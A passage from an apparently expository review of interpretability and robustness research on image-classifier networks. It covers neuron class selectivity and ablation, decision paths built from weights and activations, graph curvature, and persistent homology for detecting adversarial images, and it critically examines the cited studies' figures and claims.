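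### Removing selective neurons

Morcos and colleagues tested whether networks use their selective neurons by ablating neurons one at a time. They found little relationship between how selective a neuron was and how much accuracy fell without it. They also found that networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels as more neurons were ablated. Networks that did better on new data seemed to depend less on individual neurons.

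Zhou and colleagues replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) that overall accuracy was the wrong measure. When they removed a neuron that was selective for beds, overall accuracy barely changed, but accuracy on one class fell sharply. They concluded that selectivity predicts a neuron's importance to particular classes reasonably well. However, the class that lost accuracy was not always the one the neuron responded to most strongly, and accuracy on other classes often rose, offsetting the loss.

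This reply is right about what to measure, but the relationship it describes may be weak. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports an absolute correlation of only about 0.22 between a neuron's selectivity and the largest loss of accuracy on any single class. Some highly selective neurons were critical for a class, while many others made no difference.

Ablation itself is part of the problem, since other neurons may compensate for the one removed. Removing neurons in groups reduces this effect. In *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018), Amjad and colleagues found that their single-neuron ablations agreed with those of Morcos and colleagues, but their group ablations suggested that selectivity is mildly beneficial.

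*Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) points out a limit that applies even to group ablation. Ablation removes neurons from a network that was trained with them, so it can show that the trained network depends on those neurons, but not whether a network has to learn selective neurons to do the task well.

### Changing selectivity during training

To answer that question, Leavitt and Morcos made selectivity part of what the network was trained to achieve. Training normally minimises a loss, a number that is high when the network gives low probability to the right answers. They subtracted a second term:

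$$\text{loss} = -\sum_c y_c \log \hat{y}_c \;-\; \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

The first term is the usual loss, where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, and $\hat{y}_c$ is the probability the network gives to class $c$. $\mu_{SI}$ is the network's mean selectivity, averaged within each layer and then across layers. Training encourages selective neurons when $\alpha$ is positive and discourages them when it is negative. The average excludes the output layer, whose neurons have to be selective because each represents a class.

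With ordinary training on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, ResNet18 had a mean selectivity of 0.35 and a test accuracy of 51.6%. Setting $\alpha$ to −1 reduced selectivity to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.6%. Accuracy returned to about its original level when selectivity was 0.12, roughly a third of its normal value, and fell as selectivity decreased further.

In ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity did not improve accuracy. Reducing it by a factor of about 2.5 had no effect, and reducing it almost to zero lowered accuracy by about 2%. Raising selectivity harmed every network tested. In ResNet18, even the smallest increase tested significantly reduced accuracy, and with $\alpha = 5$ accuracy fell to about 25%.

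Leavitt and Morcos also searched for the weighted sums of neurons with the highest selectivity, because a network could spread a "dog" signal over several neurons so that only their weighted sum was selective. These sums also became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where the highest achievable selectivity hardly changed. This makes sense, since the network must separate the classes before the output layer can assign a label. The result therefore applies mainly to neurons further from the output.

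### Opposite effects on attack and on ordinary change

In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos used the same method to study robustness. They tested the networks on versions of the two image sets with ordinary disturbances, which included changes in brightness and contrast, noise and distortion, each at five levels of severity. Reducing selectivity in ResNet18 raised average accuracy on these images from 13.5% to 17%. Accuracy improved for all 15 kinds of disturbance in ResNet18 and for 14 of 19 in ResNet20. Both networks still showed a gain when Leavitt and Morcos divided accuracy on disturbed images by accuracy on clean ones, so better performance on clean images does not explain it.

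Selectivity had the opposite effect under adversarial attack. As PGD and a simpler one-step attack became stronger, networks with low selectivity lost accuracy faster, while those with high selectivity lost it more slowly. The highly selective networks started from lower accuracy on clean images, so their advantage appeared only once the attacks were fairly strong. To check whether high selectivity merely made it harder for the attacks to find a good direction in which to change the image, Leavitt and Morcos made adversarial examples using networks with normal selectivity and tested the other networks on them. The highly selective networks still did better when the disturbances were large.

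The relationship also held in the other direction, as training with PGD examples increased selectivity and AugMix, a method that trains networks on mixtures of altered images, reduced it slightly. But changing selectivity made no difference on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that networks tend to get wrong, so the benefit for ordinary disturbances does not extend to all difficult images.

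### Why the effects might differ

Leavitt and Morcos explain the reversal in terms of dimensionality, the number of independent directions in which a layer's activations vary. They estimated it by using principal component analysis to count the directions needed to account for 95% of the variation. In the early layers, networks with low selectivity had higher dimensionality. Disturbances also changed these networks' activations in more directions, and attacks did this much more than ordinary disturbances.

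In a simplified model, spreading information over more neurons makes an attack more powerful relative to random noise. Suppose a class score is the sum of $n$ neurons' activations, and a disturbance can shift each activation by 1. Noise shifts some up and others down, so the shifts partly cancel out and the sum typically moves by about $\sqrt{n}$. An attacker can try to push all of them the same way, which would move the sum by $n$. With 4 neurons, noise moves the score by about 2 and the attack moves it by 4. With 100 neurons, noise moves it by about 10 and the attack by 100.

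Real networks are more complicated, but two other measurements fit this picture. A small change to the image changed the output more in networks with low selectivity than in networks with high selectivity. Neurons in the low-selectivity networks also responded to small changes more consistently from one image to the next, which gives an attacker more neurons to exploit on any given image.

The evidence for this account is still mostly correlational. Leavitt and Morcos changed selectivity and observed that dimensionality changed with it, but they did not change dimensionality while holding selectivity fixed. The penalty also alters weights throughout the network, so something other than selectivity could have caused the difference in robustness.

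A network can still become more robust to both random noise and adversarial attack. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training raised VGG-16's accuracy under the heaviest random noise from 39.9% to 79.5% and also made it more resistant to attack. If that training also made the network's neurons more selective, as PGD training did for Leavitt and Morcos, its other effects must have outweighed the harm that selectivity did to noise robustness. A high selectivity score is therefore a poor sign of robustness unless the networks being compared are otherwise alike and the kind of disturbance is known.

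Class selectivity is easy to understand, and changing it affects robustness, but networks can perform well with very little of it. Knowing that a neuron prefers dogs does not show whether the network needs such a neuron or whether more of them would make the network safer.

### Replies and later work

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes that studying class selectivity in single neurons may be a "red herring" for understanding a network. This seems right for class selectivity in early and middle layers, but too strong for single neurons in general. A neuron that detects vertical edges, for example, may respond to both cats and trucks. Its class selectivity would be low, even though it has a clear function that the network might depend on. Morcos and colleagues noted that they had tested selectivity only for classes, not for simpler features such as edges.

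Simpler features, such as the orientation of edges, may behave differently. Leavitt and Morcos describe a 2018 study in which Ukita found that networks whose neurons were more selective for edge orientation did better on new images, and that removing those neurons did more damage than removing less selective ones. Results from language models are mixed. Dalvi and colleagues found that removing neurons selective for linguistic features hurt performance more than removing others, while Donnelly and Roegiest got unclear results when they removed the neuron that tracks positive and negative reviews. Neurons that respond to several unrelated features are also hard to describe with a single label.

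It is odd that networks learn class-selective neurons if they can manage without them. To find out why they do, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked ResNet-50 networks as they trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the training images). Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch. It then fell over the next few epochs in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

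They then penalized selectivity in all but the last group of layers, 20 times as strongly as in the setting that had given ResNet18 its best accuracy. Networks penalized from the start learned significantly less well, but those penalized only after one epoch or later did almost as well as networks with no penalty. Leavitt and Morcos's finding that selectivity is largely unnecessary may therefore not hold for the very beginning of training, although such a strong penalty could also have disrupted early learning in other ways. At the original strength, applying the penalty from the start made little difference.

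Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective neurons provide a crude shortcut while the network is still simple, and that later training makes most of them unnecessary. Their ablations of fully trained networks fit this idea. In the early and middle layers, removing the most selective neurons did less damage than removing neurons at random, while in the last group of layers it did more. A "dog detector" near the output may well help the network recognise dogs, but one in an early layer could be left over from the start of training.

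## Tracing paths through weights and activations

A neuron's effect on the next layer depends on both its activation and its outgoing weights. An activation of 3 across a connection with weight 0 contributes nothing to the next neuron, while an activation of 0.5 across a weight of 2 contributes 1. Ranking these two neurons by activation would put the one with no effect first. Ranking connections by weight is also flawed, because a connection with a large weight contributes nothing when the activation of the neuron before it is 0.

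Several methods therefore trace a path, a set of neurons or connections that leads from the input to the output, using the product $w_{ij}a_i$ or something derived from it. *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction* (2019) borrows an idea from compilers, which identify the sequences of instructions that a program runs most often. For each neuron on the path, its method keeps the fewest incoming connections whose products add up to at least a chosen share of that neuron's total. If the products are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the chosen share is 60%, the first connection is enough because it supplies two-thirds of the total. The path describes how the network handled one image, and an unusual path can indicate an adversarial example.

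A path shows where in the network the work happened. It may or may not show what the work was.

### Why keeping the answer is not enough

*Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that highly activated neurons may not be critical to a prediction, so it looks for a subset of neurons that gives nearly the same prediction as the whole network. However, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) showed in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* that such a subset can have little to do with the input image.

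But removing some neurons can activate others. Suppose a neuron receives +2 from one neuron and −3 from another. Its total is −1, so it stays inactive. If a researcher removes the neuron that supplied −3, the total becomes 2 and the receiving neuron activates. The reduced network may then reach the original answer through a neuron that did not contribute to that answer in the full network.

To show how severe this problem can be, Khakzar and colleagues wrote an algorithm that removed the least important neurons first but never removed silent ones. When they applied it to VGG-16 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and kept 10% of the neurons, about 69% of those kept had been silent on the original photograph. They designed this algorithm to fail, but a published method that learns a gate for each neuron also selected silent neurons, which made up about 8% of its selection when it used its usual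 starting values.

Selecting neurons by their contribution avoids the problem, because an inactive neuron contributes nothing. Khakzar and colleagues estimated contributions by multiplying activations by gradients, as NAC does, or by a more careful version of that calculation. They then restricted the network to each path and generated an image that strongly activated its output. For a photograph of figs, the paths chosen by contribution produced images of figs, while most of the paths chosen to preserve the answer produced images unrelated to the photograph. Choosing by contribution keeps the parts of the network that carry information about the object, though it doesn't show how the network combines that information.

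### Neuron Path Coverage

In *NPC*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) used contributions to build a new coverage measure, Neuron Path Coverage. They hoped it would reflect a network's decision logic more closely than counts of active neurons do.

The method begins with a relevance score for every neuron. A technique called layer-wise relevance propagation takes the network's score for the class it chose and divides it among the neurons of the layer before, then repeats this back to the input. The relevances in each layer add up to the original score. In the simplest version, each neuron $j$ passes its relevance back in proportion to the products it received:

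$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ij}a_i}{\sum_k w_{kj}a_k}\,R_j$$

A positive relevance means that the neuron supported the chosen class, and a negative one means that it counted against it.

The critical decision path consists of the most relevant neurons in each layer. Xie and colleagues add neurons in order of relevance until the sum of their relevances exceeds a share $\alpha$ of the class score. For example, if the class score is 6 and $\alpha$ is 0.7, the sum must exceed 4.2. In a layer with three neurons whose relevances are 4, 3 and −1, the path then includes the first two.

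Every training image has its own path, so Xie and colleagues group the paths within each class the network predicts. They write each path as a list of ones and zeros, with a one for every neuron on the path, and sort the lists into a few clusters. They then merge each cluster into a single path by keeping the neurons that appear in more than a chosen share of its members. One cluster of dogs might contain mainly white dogs and another mainly dogs with long ears.

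A new image's path can be compared with the paths from training. In each layer, the similarity is the number of neurons the two paths share divided by the number that appear in either. If they share three neurons and five appear in at least one of them, the similarity is 0.6. The structural version of Neuron Path Coverage divides the range of possible similarities into intervals and gives the share of intervals that a test set reaches, over all layers and clusters. Within a cluster, a second version finds the training image whose path is most similar to the new image's path, then measures how far apart the two images' activations are along the merged path.

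Xie and colleagues expect mistakes when an image takes a path unlike any in training, or a path typical of another class, such as when an image of a dog takes a path typical of cats.

### Do the paths matter to the decision?

To find out, they set all the neurons on each image's path to zero and checked whether the network's answer changed. They then restored those neurons and removed all the others. They also removed only the most relevant fifth of each path. The ImageNet network in the table distinguishes only ten classes.

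| Network and data | Neurons on the path | Answers changed: path removed | Answers changed: all other neurons removed | Answers changed: top fifth of path removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-layer network, MNIST | 12.8% | 95.8% | 1.9% | 99.1% |
| 12-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 20.9% | 100% | 0% | 9.1% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 17.9% | 100% | 0.1% | 97.9% |
| AlexNet, house numbers | 23.0% | 100% | 2.1% | 100% |
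| VGG-16, ImageNet | 41.1% | 99.3% | 12.5% | 73.2% |

These paths appear both necessary and sufficient, partly because of how Xie and colleagues chose them. In the last layer before the output, a neuron's relevance is essentially its contribution to the class score. Removing a path with $\alpha = 0.7$ removes more than 70% of that score by definition, and removing everything else also removes the evidence against the class. The test confirms that the relevance scores work, but it would have been surprising if the network had still given the same answers without these paths.

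The 12-layer network is harder to interpret. Removing a whole path always changed the answer, but removing the most relevant fifth of its neurons changed it only 9% of the time. Xie and colleagues take this to mean that all the neurons on its paths are important. It could equally mean that the neurons back each other up, so the network can lose any fifth of them without much harm. In that case, the neurons are critical as a group, but we learn little about the importance of any single one.

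The merged paths provide better evidence, since the same set of neurons has to work for many images. In the same 12-layer network, removing merged paths with 5.4% of the neurons changed 98.2% of answers, while removing all the other neurons changed 1.6%. But the researchers removed each merged path only for images in its own cluster. If removing a "cat" path also ruined the network's answers on trucks, the path would be important to the network in general rather than to its recognition of cats.

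Paths differ between classes. In VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the paths of two images had an average similarity of 0.67 when the images were of the same class and 0.32 when they were of different classes. Within a class, the paths of images in different clusters were about as dissimilar as those of images of different classes, which Xie and colleagues took as a sign that the network uses several kinds of logic for one class. But the clustering algorithm looks for dissimilar groups, so some dissimilarity between clusters was inevitable. In the ImageNet network, paths were no more alike within a cluster than within a class in general. The most suggestive evidence is that one cluster of fours in the MNIST network contained digits that look rather like nines. A person had to look at the images to notice this, because a path is only a list of neurons.

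Path coverage behaves better than neuron coverage as a measure of test sets. When Xie and colleagues replaced between 1% and 10% of a set of 1,000 images with errors or adversarial examples, path coverage usually rose with the number replaced. They rescaled each measure's changes before comparing them, so the results show how steadily coverage rose but not whether it rose enough to be useful. On sets of 500 images, the structural version of path coverage also had correlations of 0.82 to 0.97 with the variety of the network's answers. Some of that correlation is automatic, because each class has its own paths and a test set that gets only one answer cannot reach the other classes' paths. They did not test whether networks with higher path coverage are more robust, an expectation that failed for neuron coverage.

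### Paths as alarms

Contributions can also help predict errors on single images. *Leveraging Model Interpretability and Stability to increase Model Robustness* (Wu, Michel and Briot, 2019) uses conductance, which adds up a neuron's contribution to the class score as the input changes in small steps from a blank image to the real one. In one example, InceptionV3 called an orange a matchstick with a probability of 0.991, and gave a real matchstick 0.999. Although these probabilities are nearly equal, one neuron contributed 1.62 on average to correct "matchstick" answers and only 0.25 to wrong ones.

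Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise errors from the contributions of all the neurons in the last convolutional layer. On validation images, it had an AUROC of 0.93 for CIFAR-10 and 0.94 for two subsets of ImageNet. They then combined it with a second signal, how often the answer changed when they slightly altered the network's weights. On 5,000 test images, the combination caught 495 of the 556 errors but also flagged 630 correct answers, so more than half of its alarms were false.

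A plausible interpretation of this detector is that the network classified the orange as a matchstick with little contribution from the neurons that normally support that answer. *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector with no such interpretation. Each path has one neuron per layer. The search starts with a random path, swaps one neuron at a time for another in the same layer, and keeps the swap if the new path better separates normal images from a sample of abnormal ones. Several of these paths then vote on each new image. Zhao and colleagues report that this outperforms earlier detectors on adversarial examples, OOD images and noise. The search doesn't use the weights between the chosen neurons, so they are useful places to take measurements, but each may have little influence on the next.

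### From connections to class separation

In *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Khaitan and Banerjee (2026) use paths to assess a whole network. They suppose that images of the same class take similar paths, and that a robust network keeps the paths of different classes apart.

For each image, they calculate the product $c_{ij} = w_{ij}a_i$ for every connection in a layer. They call a connection significant if its product is large compared with the total reaching the same neuron:

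$$S_{ij} = 1 \ \text{ if } \ |c_{ij}| > n\sum_k c_{kj}, \ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs to the layer. They then calculate how often each connection is significant for each class. If a connection is significant on 80 of 100 cat images, its value for cats is $p = 0.8$. A quantity that equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise is a Bernoulli variable, so each class gets one Bernoulli variable for every connection.

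To compare two classes, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\text{KL} = \sum_{i,j}\left[p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}} + (1-p_{ij})\log\frac{1-p_{ij}}{1-q_{ij}}\right]$$

Here $p_{ij}$ and $q_{ij}$ are the probabilities for the two classes. If the connection above is significant on only 30% of truck images, it adds 0.53 to the divergence between cats and trucks. If the two probabilities are equal, it adds nothing. The network's class separation is the average divergence over all pairs of classes. Khaitan and Banerjee also measure each class's entropy, which is low when every connection is either almost always or almost never significant for that class. They expect a robust network to have high separation and low entropy.

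As printed, the threshold makes all the connections into a neuron significant if the total of their products is negative and none of them if it is positive, except when positive and negative products nearly cancel. For example, products of 2, 1 and 0 give a total of 3 and a threshold of 9, so no connection is significant. Products of −2, 1 and 0 give a total of −1 and a threshold of −3, so all three are significant, including the one that contributes nothing. In the last layer, the total is a class's score before the constant is added, so the measure would mostly reflect which classes have negative scores. These can be read from the network's output without tracing any paths. The formula may contain a misprint, but the results are hard to interpret without knowing which rule produced them.

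### Networks that learn and networks that memorise

To test the measure, Khaitan and Banerjee compared networks trained on correct labels with networks that had memorised shuffled ones. They used a small version of AlexNet for CIFAR-10 and InceptionV3 for ImageNet. They also examined ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, an image transformer, both trained only on correct labels. Their analysis covers fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. In convolutional networks such as InceptionV3, these layers come at the end.

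They then repeated the measurements on images from other sources. For the ImageNet networks, they used ImageNet-R, which contains stylised versions of familiar classes, such as a cartoon penguin. In the table, the new images for AlexNet are TinyImageNet photographs.

| Network | Training | Class separation, original source | Class entropy, original source | Class separation, new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
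| AlexNet | None | 0.012 | 0.183 | 0.014 |
| AlexNet | Shuffled labels | 0.012 | 0.508 | 0.012 |
| AlexNet | Correct labels | 0.282 | 0.425 | 0.116 |
| InceptionV3 | None | 0.008 | 0.043 | 0.026 |
| InceptionV3 | Shuffled labels | 0.012 | 0.023 | 0.006 |
| InceptionV3 | Correct labels | 0.365 | 0.299 | 0.064 |
| ResNet-50 | None | 0.009 | 0.034 | 0.003 |
| ResNet-50 | Correct labels | 0.227 | 0.458 | 0.078 |
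| ViT-B/32 | None | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| ViT-B/32 | Correct labels | 0.121 | 0.155 | 0.034 |

Class separation is about 24 times as high in the AlexNet trained on correct labels as in the one that memorised shuffled labels, and about 32 times as high in InceptionV3. This is expected, because shuffled labels don't depend on whether an image shows a cat or a truck, so a network trained on them should have similar paths for both classes. The network's poor accuracy on new images would reveal the memorisation just as well.

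The entropy results do not support the hypothesis. Khaitan and Banerjee write that training on correct labels reduces entropy, but in their figures entropy rises in every network, for example from 0.043 to 0.299 in InceptionV3. The number of significant connections also shows no consistent pattern. Training on correct labels made significant connections rarer in InceptionV3 but more common in AlexNet's last layer. In AlexNet's second-to-last layer, they were rarest in the network that had memorised. Khaitan and Banerjee suggest that an intermediate number may be ideal, but they proposed this after seeing the results.

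### What happens with new images

In every network trained on correct labels, classes were less separated on images from a new source. Separation fell by 83% in InceptionV3, 72% in ViT-B/32 and 66% in ResNet-50. In AlexNet it fell by 59% on TinyImageNet and by 31% on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set made to resemble the original. A measure of distribution shift should change more on less similar images, as it did here. The ImageNet comparisons are less exact, because ImageNet-R has only 200 of the 1,000 classes and some sets of classes are easier to separate than others.

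These results don't show that class separation predicts robustness, because Khaitan and Banerjee did not report the networks' accuracy on the new images and tested no adversarial attacks. Their measure ranks InceptionV3 first and the transformer last on the original images, but ResNet-50 overtakes InceptionV3 on ImageNet-R. Testing whether either ranking is right would require measuring separation in many networks and comparing it with their OOD accuracy, as Dong and colleagues did for coverage and attacks.

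The measure is also poor at detecting OOD images. When Khaitan and Banerjee compared each data source with AlexNet's original test images, TinyImageNet and a set of house-number images were only slightly further away than CIFAR-10.1. So they present their framework as a way to diagnose a network's representations rather than as a detector.

### Do activations alone do as well?

Khaitan and Banerjee tried three other ways of measuring class separation and found that none gave consistent results. One measured the distance between the final layer's activations for images of different classes. By this measure, the InceptionV3 network that had memorised its labels separated classes best, scoring 29.6 compared with 15.7 for the one trained on correct labels. Training also appeared to reduce separation in ResNet-50, from 21.1 to 13.7. Another measure, which compared the activations after converting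 them to probabilities, fell with training in the transformer but rose in the other two networks.

The last hidden activations must distinguish the classes, because a trained network picks the right class by taking weighted sums of them. Raw distances also depend on how large the activations are. Dividing the distance between classes by the distance within them removes this effect. The resulting ratio rises with training from 1.02 to 1.03 in ResNet-50 and from 1.10 to 1.34 in the transformer, but it still doesn't rise in InceptionV3.

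The comparison also does not show that the successful measure works better because it includes the weights. The third alternative used the full products of weights and activations, averaged over each class, and did no better than the activations alone. The successful measure differs by converting each product to a yes or no and counting the yeses. Khaitan and Banerjee did not try the same procedure on activations alone, which would have been the fairest test of whether a path needs both quantities.

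They speculate that a few "grandmother" paths in the last layer may each matter to a particular class. The name alludes to the idea of a brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. They did not remove any of these connections to see whether the network got worse at recognising the class. Their framework can show that the network uses different connections for cats and trucks, but not what any connection contributes to recognising a cat.

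### Bottlenecks

*Analyzing Neural Network Robustness Using Graph Curvature* (Tan, Sia and colleagues, 2024) looks for connections that carry an unusually large share of the traffic through a neural network. It adapts a measure that other researchers have used to find weak points in road networks, such as a bridge that is the only link between two towns. Every trip between the towns has to cross that bridge, so closing it is very disruptive.

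For two connected points $u$ and $v$, the Ollivier–Ricci curvature is

$$\kappa(u,v) = 1 - \frac{W(u,v)}{d(u,v)}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the points and $W$ is the average distance from the neighbours of one to the neighbours of the other, using the cheapest way of pairing them up. If the points are 1 apart and their neighbours are 1.5 apart, the curvature is −0.5. A negative value marks a bottleneck, because travellers between the two neighbourhoods do best to go through this connection.

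To apply this to a network, Tan and colleagues draw a separate graph for each image. They delete all connections from inactive neurons and set each remaining connection's length to 1 divided by its weight, so larger weights give shorter connections. Lengths cannot be negative, so they set negative weights to zero and shrink the positive weights into the same neuron to keep its total input the same. For example, if the products of weight and activation entering a neuron are 4, 2 and −3, the total is 3 and the positive products add up to 6, so they halve the positive weights. The neural Ricci curvature of a connection is its curvature in the finished graph.

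The study tested small networks on MNIST. For each image, it measured how large a disturbance the image could withstand under a PGD attack, and summarised the connections' curvatures in a score that is higher when more connections have low curvature.

| Network | Training | Accuracy under attack (size 0.1) | Bottleneck score, images robust to 0.03 | Bottleneck score, images robust to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
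| Two hidden layers | Ordinary | 0.5% | 1.03 | 0.91 |
| Two hidden layers | Weight decay | 17.5% | 1.01 | 0.90 |
| Two hidden layers | Adversarial | 68.5% | 1.28 | 1.26 |
| Four hidden layers | Ordinary | 0.7% | 1.23 | 1.08 |
| Four hidden layers | Weight decay | 10.9% | 1.34 | 1.24 |
| Four hidden layers | Adversarial | 69.2% | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Convolutional | Ordinary | 40.9% | 3.60 | 3.73 |

In the four fully connected networks without adversarial training, the images that were harder to attack had fewer bottlenecks. Tan and colleagues report the same trend in every network, but in their figures the score hardly changes in the adversarially trained networks and rises slightly in the convolutional network.

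They also conclude that more robust networks have fewer bottlenecks, but the figures suggest the opposite. Adversarial training raised the two-layer network's accuracy under attack from 0.5% to 68.5%, and also raised its bottleneck score. The score may help identify fragile images within an ordinary network, but it would rank the robustness of these networks in the wrong order.

Tan and colleagues propose training networks with a penalty on bottlenecks, which would show whether bottlenecks cause fragility or only accompany it. Even if they do cause it, the curvature of a connection measures only how much the network relies on it and does not show what the connection is for.

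### Exact paths in piecewise-linear networks

In one sense, a path can identify a computation exactly. Once we know which ReLU neurons are active, the rest of the calculation is multiplying and adding, so the whole network reduces to a single linear formula.

A network might have one input $x$, two neurons that compute $\max(0, x-1)$ and $\max(0, 3-x)$, and an output that adds twice the first neuron's value to the second's. When $x$ is 2, both neurons are active and the output is $2(x-1) + (3-x) = x+1$. When $x$ is 4, only the first is active and the output is $2x-2$. Each pattern of active neurons has its own linear formula, so the network computes a piecewise linear function.

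In *Investigating the Compositional Structure Of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues turned these patterns into a graph. Each point is a pattern of active and inactive neurons in one layer, and a line joins two patterns in successive layers if some image produces both. An image's path is the sequence of patterns it produces. They grouped images that share a pattern in the last layer, and split any group with mixed predictions according to the patterns in earlier layers.

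The experiments used three five-layer networks with accuracies on MNIST between 95.8% and 98.3%. The largest groups had up to 2,000 images, but the average was only three to five. Misclassified images were mostly alone in their groups, so a small group is a rough warning sign of an error. It is a weak sign, because the groups greatly outnumber the errors, so most small groups must contain correctly classified images.

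These paths avoid the doubts about relevance scores and thresholds, since the active neurons and the weights together determine the exact formula the network applies to an image. But an MNIST image has 784 pixels and the network gives ten scores, so the formula has 7,840 coefficients. Even images in the same group can have different formulas, because different neurons may be active in the earlier layers, so the formula for one handwritten four may not show how the network would score another.

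## Treating the network as a graph: topology and clusters

Path methods follow a computation from one layer to the next. Other methods look at the whole graph to see whether its neurons fall into separate groups, how strongly those groups connect, and whether the connections form loops. Some researchers summarize this structure in a few numbers and use them to predict errors. Others look for clusters of closely connected neurons and try to find out what each cluster does.

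### Persistent homology

Whether two neurons count as connected usually depends on a threshold, and an arbitrary choice of threshold can greatly change a result, as it did for neuron coverage. Persistent homology avoids this choice by recording how the graph changes across all thresholds. It comes from topology, the branch of mathematics that studies properties such as how many separate pieces or holes a shape has.

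Suppose a network has four neurons, A, B, C and D, and a researcher measures how strongly each pair's activations correlate over a set of images. In absolute value, the correlation is 0.9 for A and B, 0.8 for C and D, 0.3 for B and C, and below 0.3 for the other pairs. The researcher starts with no connections and gradually lowers a threshold from 1, connecting each pair when the threshold reaches its correlation.

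| Threshold | New connection | Separate groups |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | None | A; B; C; D |
| 0.9 | A and B | A, B; C; D |
| 0.8 | C and D | A, B; C, D |
| 0.3 | B and C | A, B, C, D |

Each separate group is a component. The components merge at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and these three numbers summarise the graph. The gap between 0.8 and 0.3 suggests that the network really has two groups, since they stay separate over a wide range of thresholds.

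Researchers often replace each correlation with a distance, 1 minus its absolute value, so the merges happen at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. They then plot a persistence diagram, in which each point gives the distances at which a component appears (its birth) and merges into another (its death). Ballester, Arnal Clemente and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis*, note that the merging distances are also the lengths of the connections in the graph's minimum spanning tree, the set of connections that joins all the neurons with the smallest total length.

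Swapping the neurons' names leaves the three numbers unchanged, so the numbers contain no information about which neuron does what. They don't even determine how the neurons are grouped. If the correlations were 0.9 between A and B, 0.8 between B and C, and 0.3 between C and D, the components would merge at the same three values, but A, B and C would form one group and D would be on its own.

Persistent homology can also record loops. Suppose four neurons have a correlation of 0.5 for the pairs AB, BC, CD and DA, but only 0.1 for AC and BD. At a threshold of 0.5, the neurons form a ring with a hole. Three neurons that are all connected to each other count as a filled triangle, so the last two connections fill the hole when they appear at 0.1. Measured by distance, which is one minus the correlation, the hole is born at 0.5 and dies at 0.9.

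### Detecting adversarial images

In *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology*, Gebhart and Schrater (2017) used connected components to detect adversarial examples. They trained a small convolutional network to 98.7% accuracy on MNIST. Like neural Ricci curvature, their method builds a separate graph for each image. The strength of a connection is the absolute value of its weight multiplied by the activation of the neuron before it, and the method keeps only the strongest 1% of connections in each layer.

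They added these connections from strongest to weakest and recorded how long each component lasted before it merged with another. The components that lasted longer than a chosen minimum made up the image's persistent subgraph. This subgraph consists of particular neurons and connections, so it preserves information that a persistence diagram loses.

They then took 50 images of digits and altered each one in nine ways, so that the network would classify it as each of the other digits. One set of 450 adversarial images used changes just large enough to alter the answer. Another used changes about twice as large, which made the network give the wrong answer with high confidence. They tested four detectors on each set, together with 450 unaltered images. The table gives each detector's accuracy at its best setting.

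| Sign of an attack | Small changes | Larger changes |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the subgraph best match a digit other than the network's answer | 86.4% | 92.5% |
| Neurons in the subgraph match all digits unusually well on average | 88.5% | 93.8% |
| Average connection strength is unusual | 93.1% | 95.0% |
| Subgraph has unusually many connections | 96.9% | 98.4% |

The most accurate detector counted connections. The two detectors that compared the subgraph's neurons with those typical of each digit were less accurate, although their results are closer to a description of what went wrong. Gebhart and Schrater did not know why adversarial images produced more connections, but suggested it might be a side effect of the method used to create the images.

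The connection count was also sensitive to the minimum lifetime. For the smaller changes, it missed 10 of the 450 adversarial images when the minimum was 0.1, but 158 when it was 0.05. The researchers compared these settings on the same images that they used to report accuracy, so the best figures are probably optimistic. They expected that an attacker who knew about the detector could not easily evade it, but did not test this. Carlini and Wagner had already defeated ten other detectors, partly by designing attacks against them.

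In a later paper, *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks*, Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton (2019) used persistent subgraphs to study how adversarial attacks work. They trained a simple classifier to recognise an image's class from its subgraph alone. When they gave it 2,000 adversarial images, it recovered the original class in 70.3% to 83.4% of cases, depending on the network and on whether the images were of digits or clothing. They conclude that an attack mostly alters the original image's pattern of activity, rather than adding the pattern of the wrong class.

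This is plausible, but the recovery rate is weak evidence for it. An adversarial image looks almost the same as the original, so its activations in the early layers should be similar too. A classifier that uses connections from every layer may recover the right class mainly from these early layers, even if the connections in later layers closely resemble those for the wrong class. Repeating the test on each layer separately would help distinguish these possibilities.

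### Connections that training neglected

Goibert, Ricatte and Dohmatob (2022), in *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks*, criticised an earlier paper by Gebhart and Schrater for finding topological differences without explaining them. Their own explanation builds on the finding that researchers can often remove most of a network's connections without reducing accuracy. Goibert and colleagues suggest that ordinary images rely on a few well-trained "highway" connections, while adversarial images also use the less well-trained ones.

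To find neglected connections, they compare the size of each weight before and after training:

$$\text{magnitude increase} = |w_{\text{trained}}| - |w_{\text{initial}}|$$

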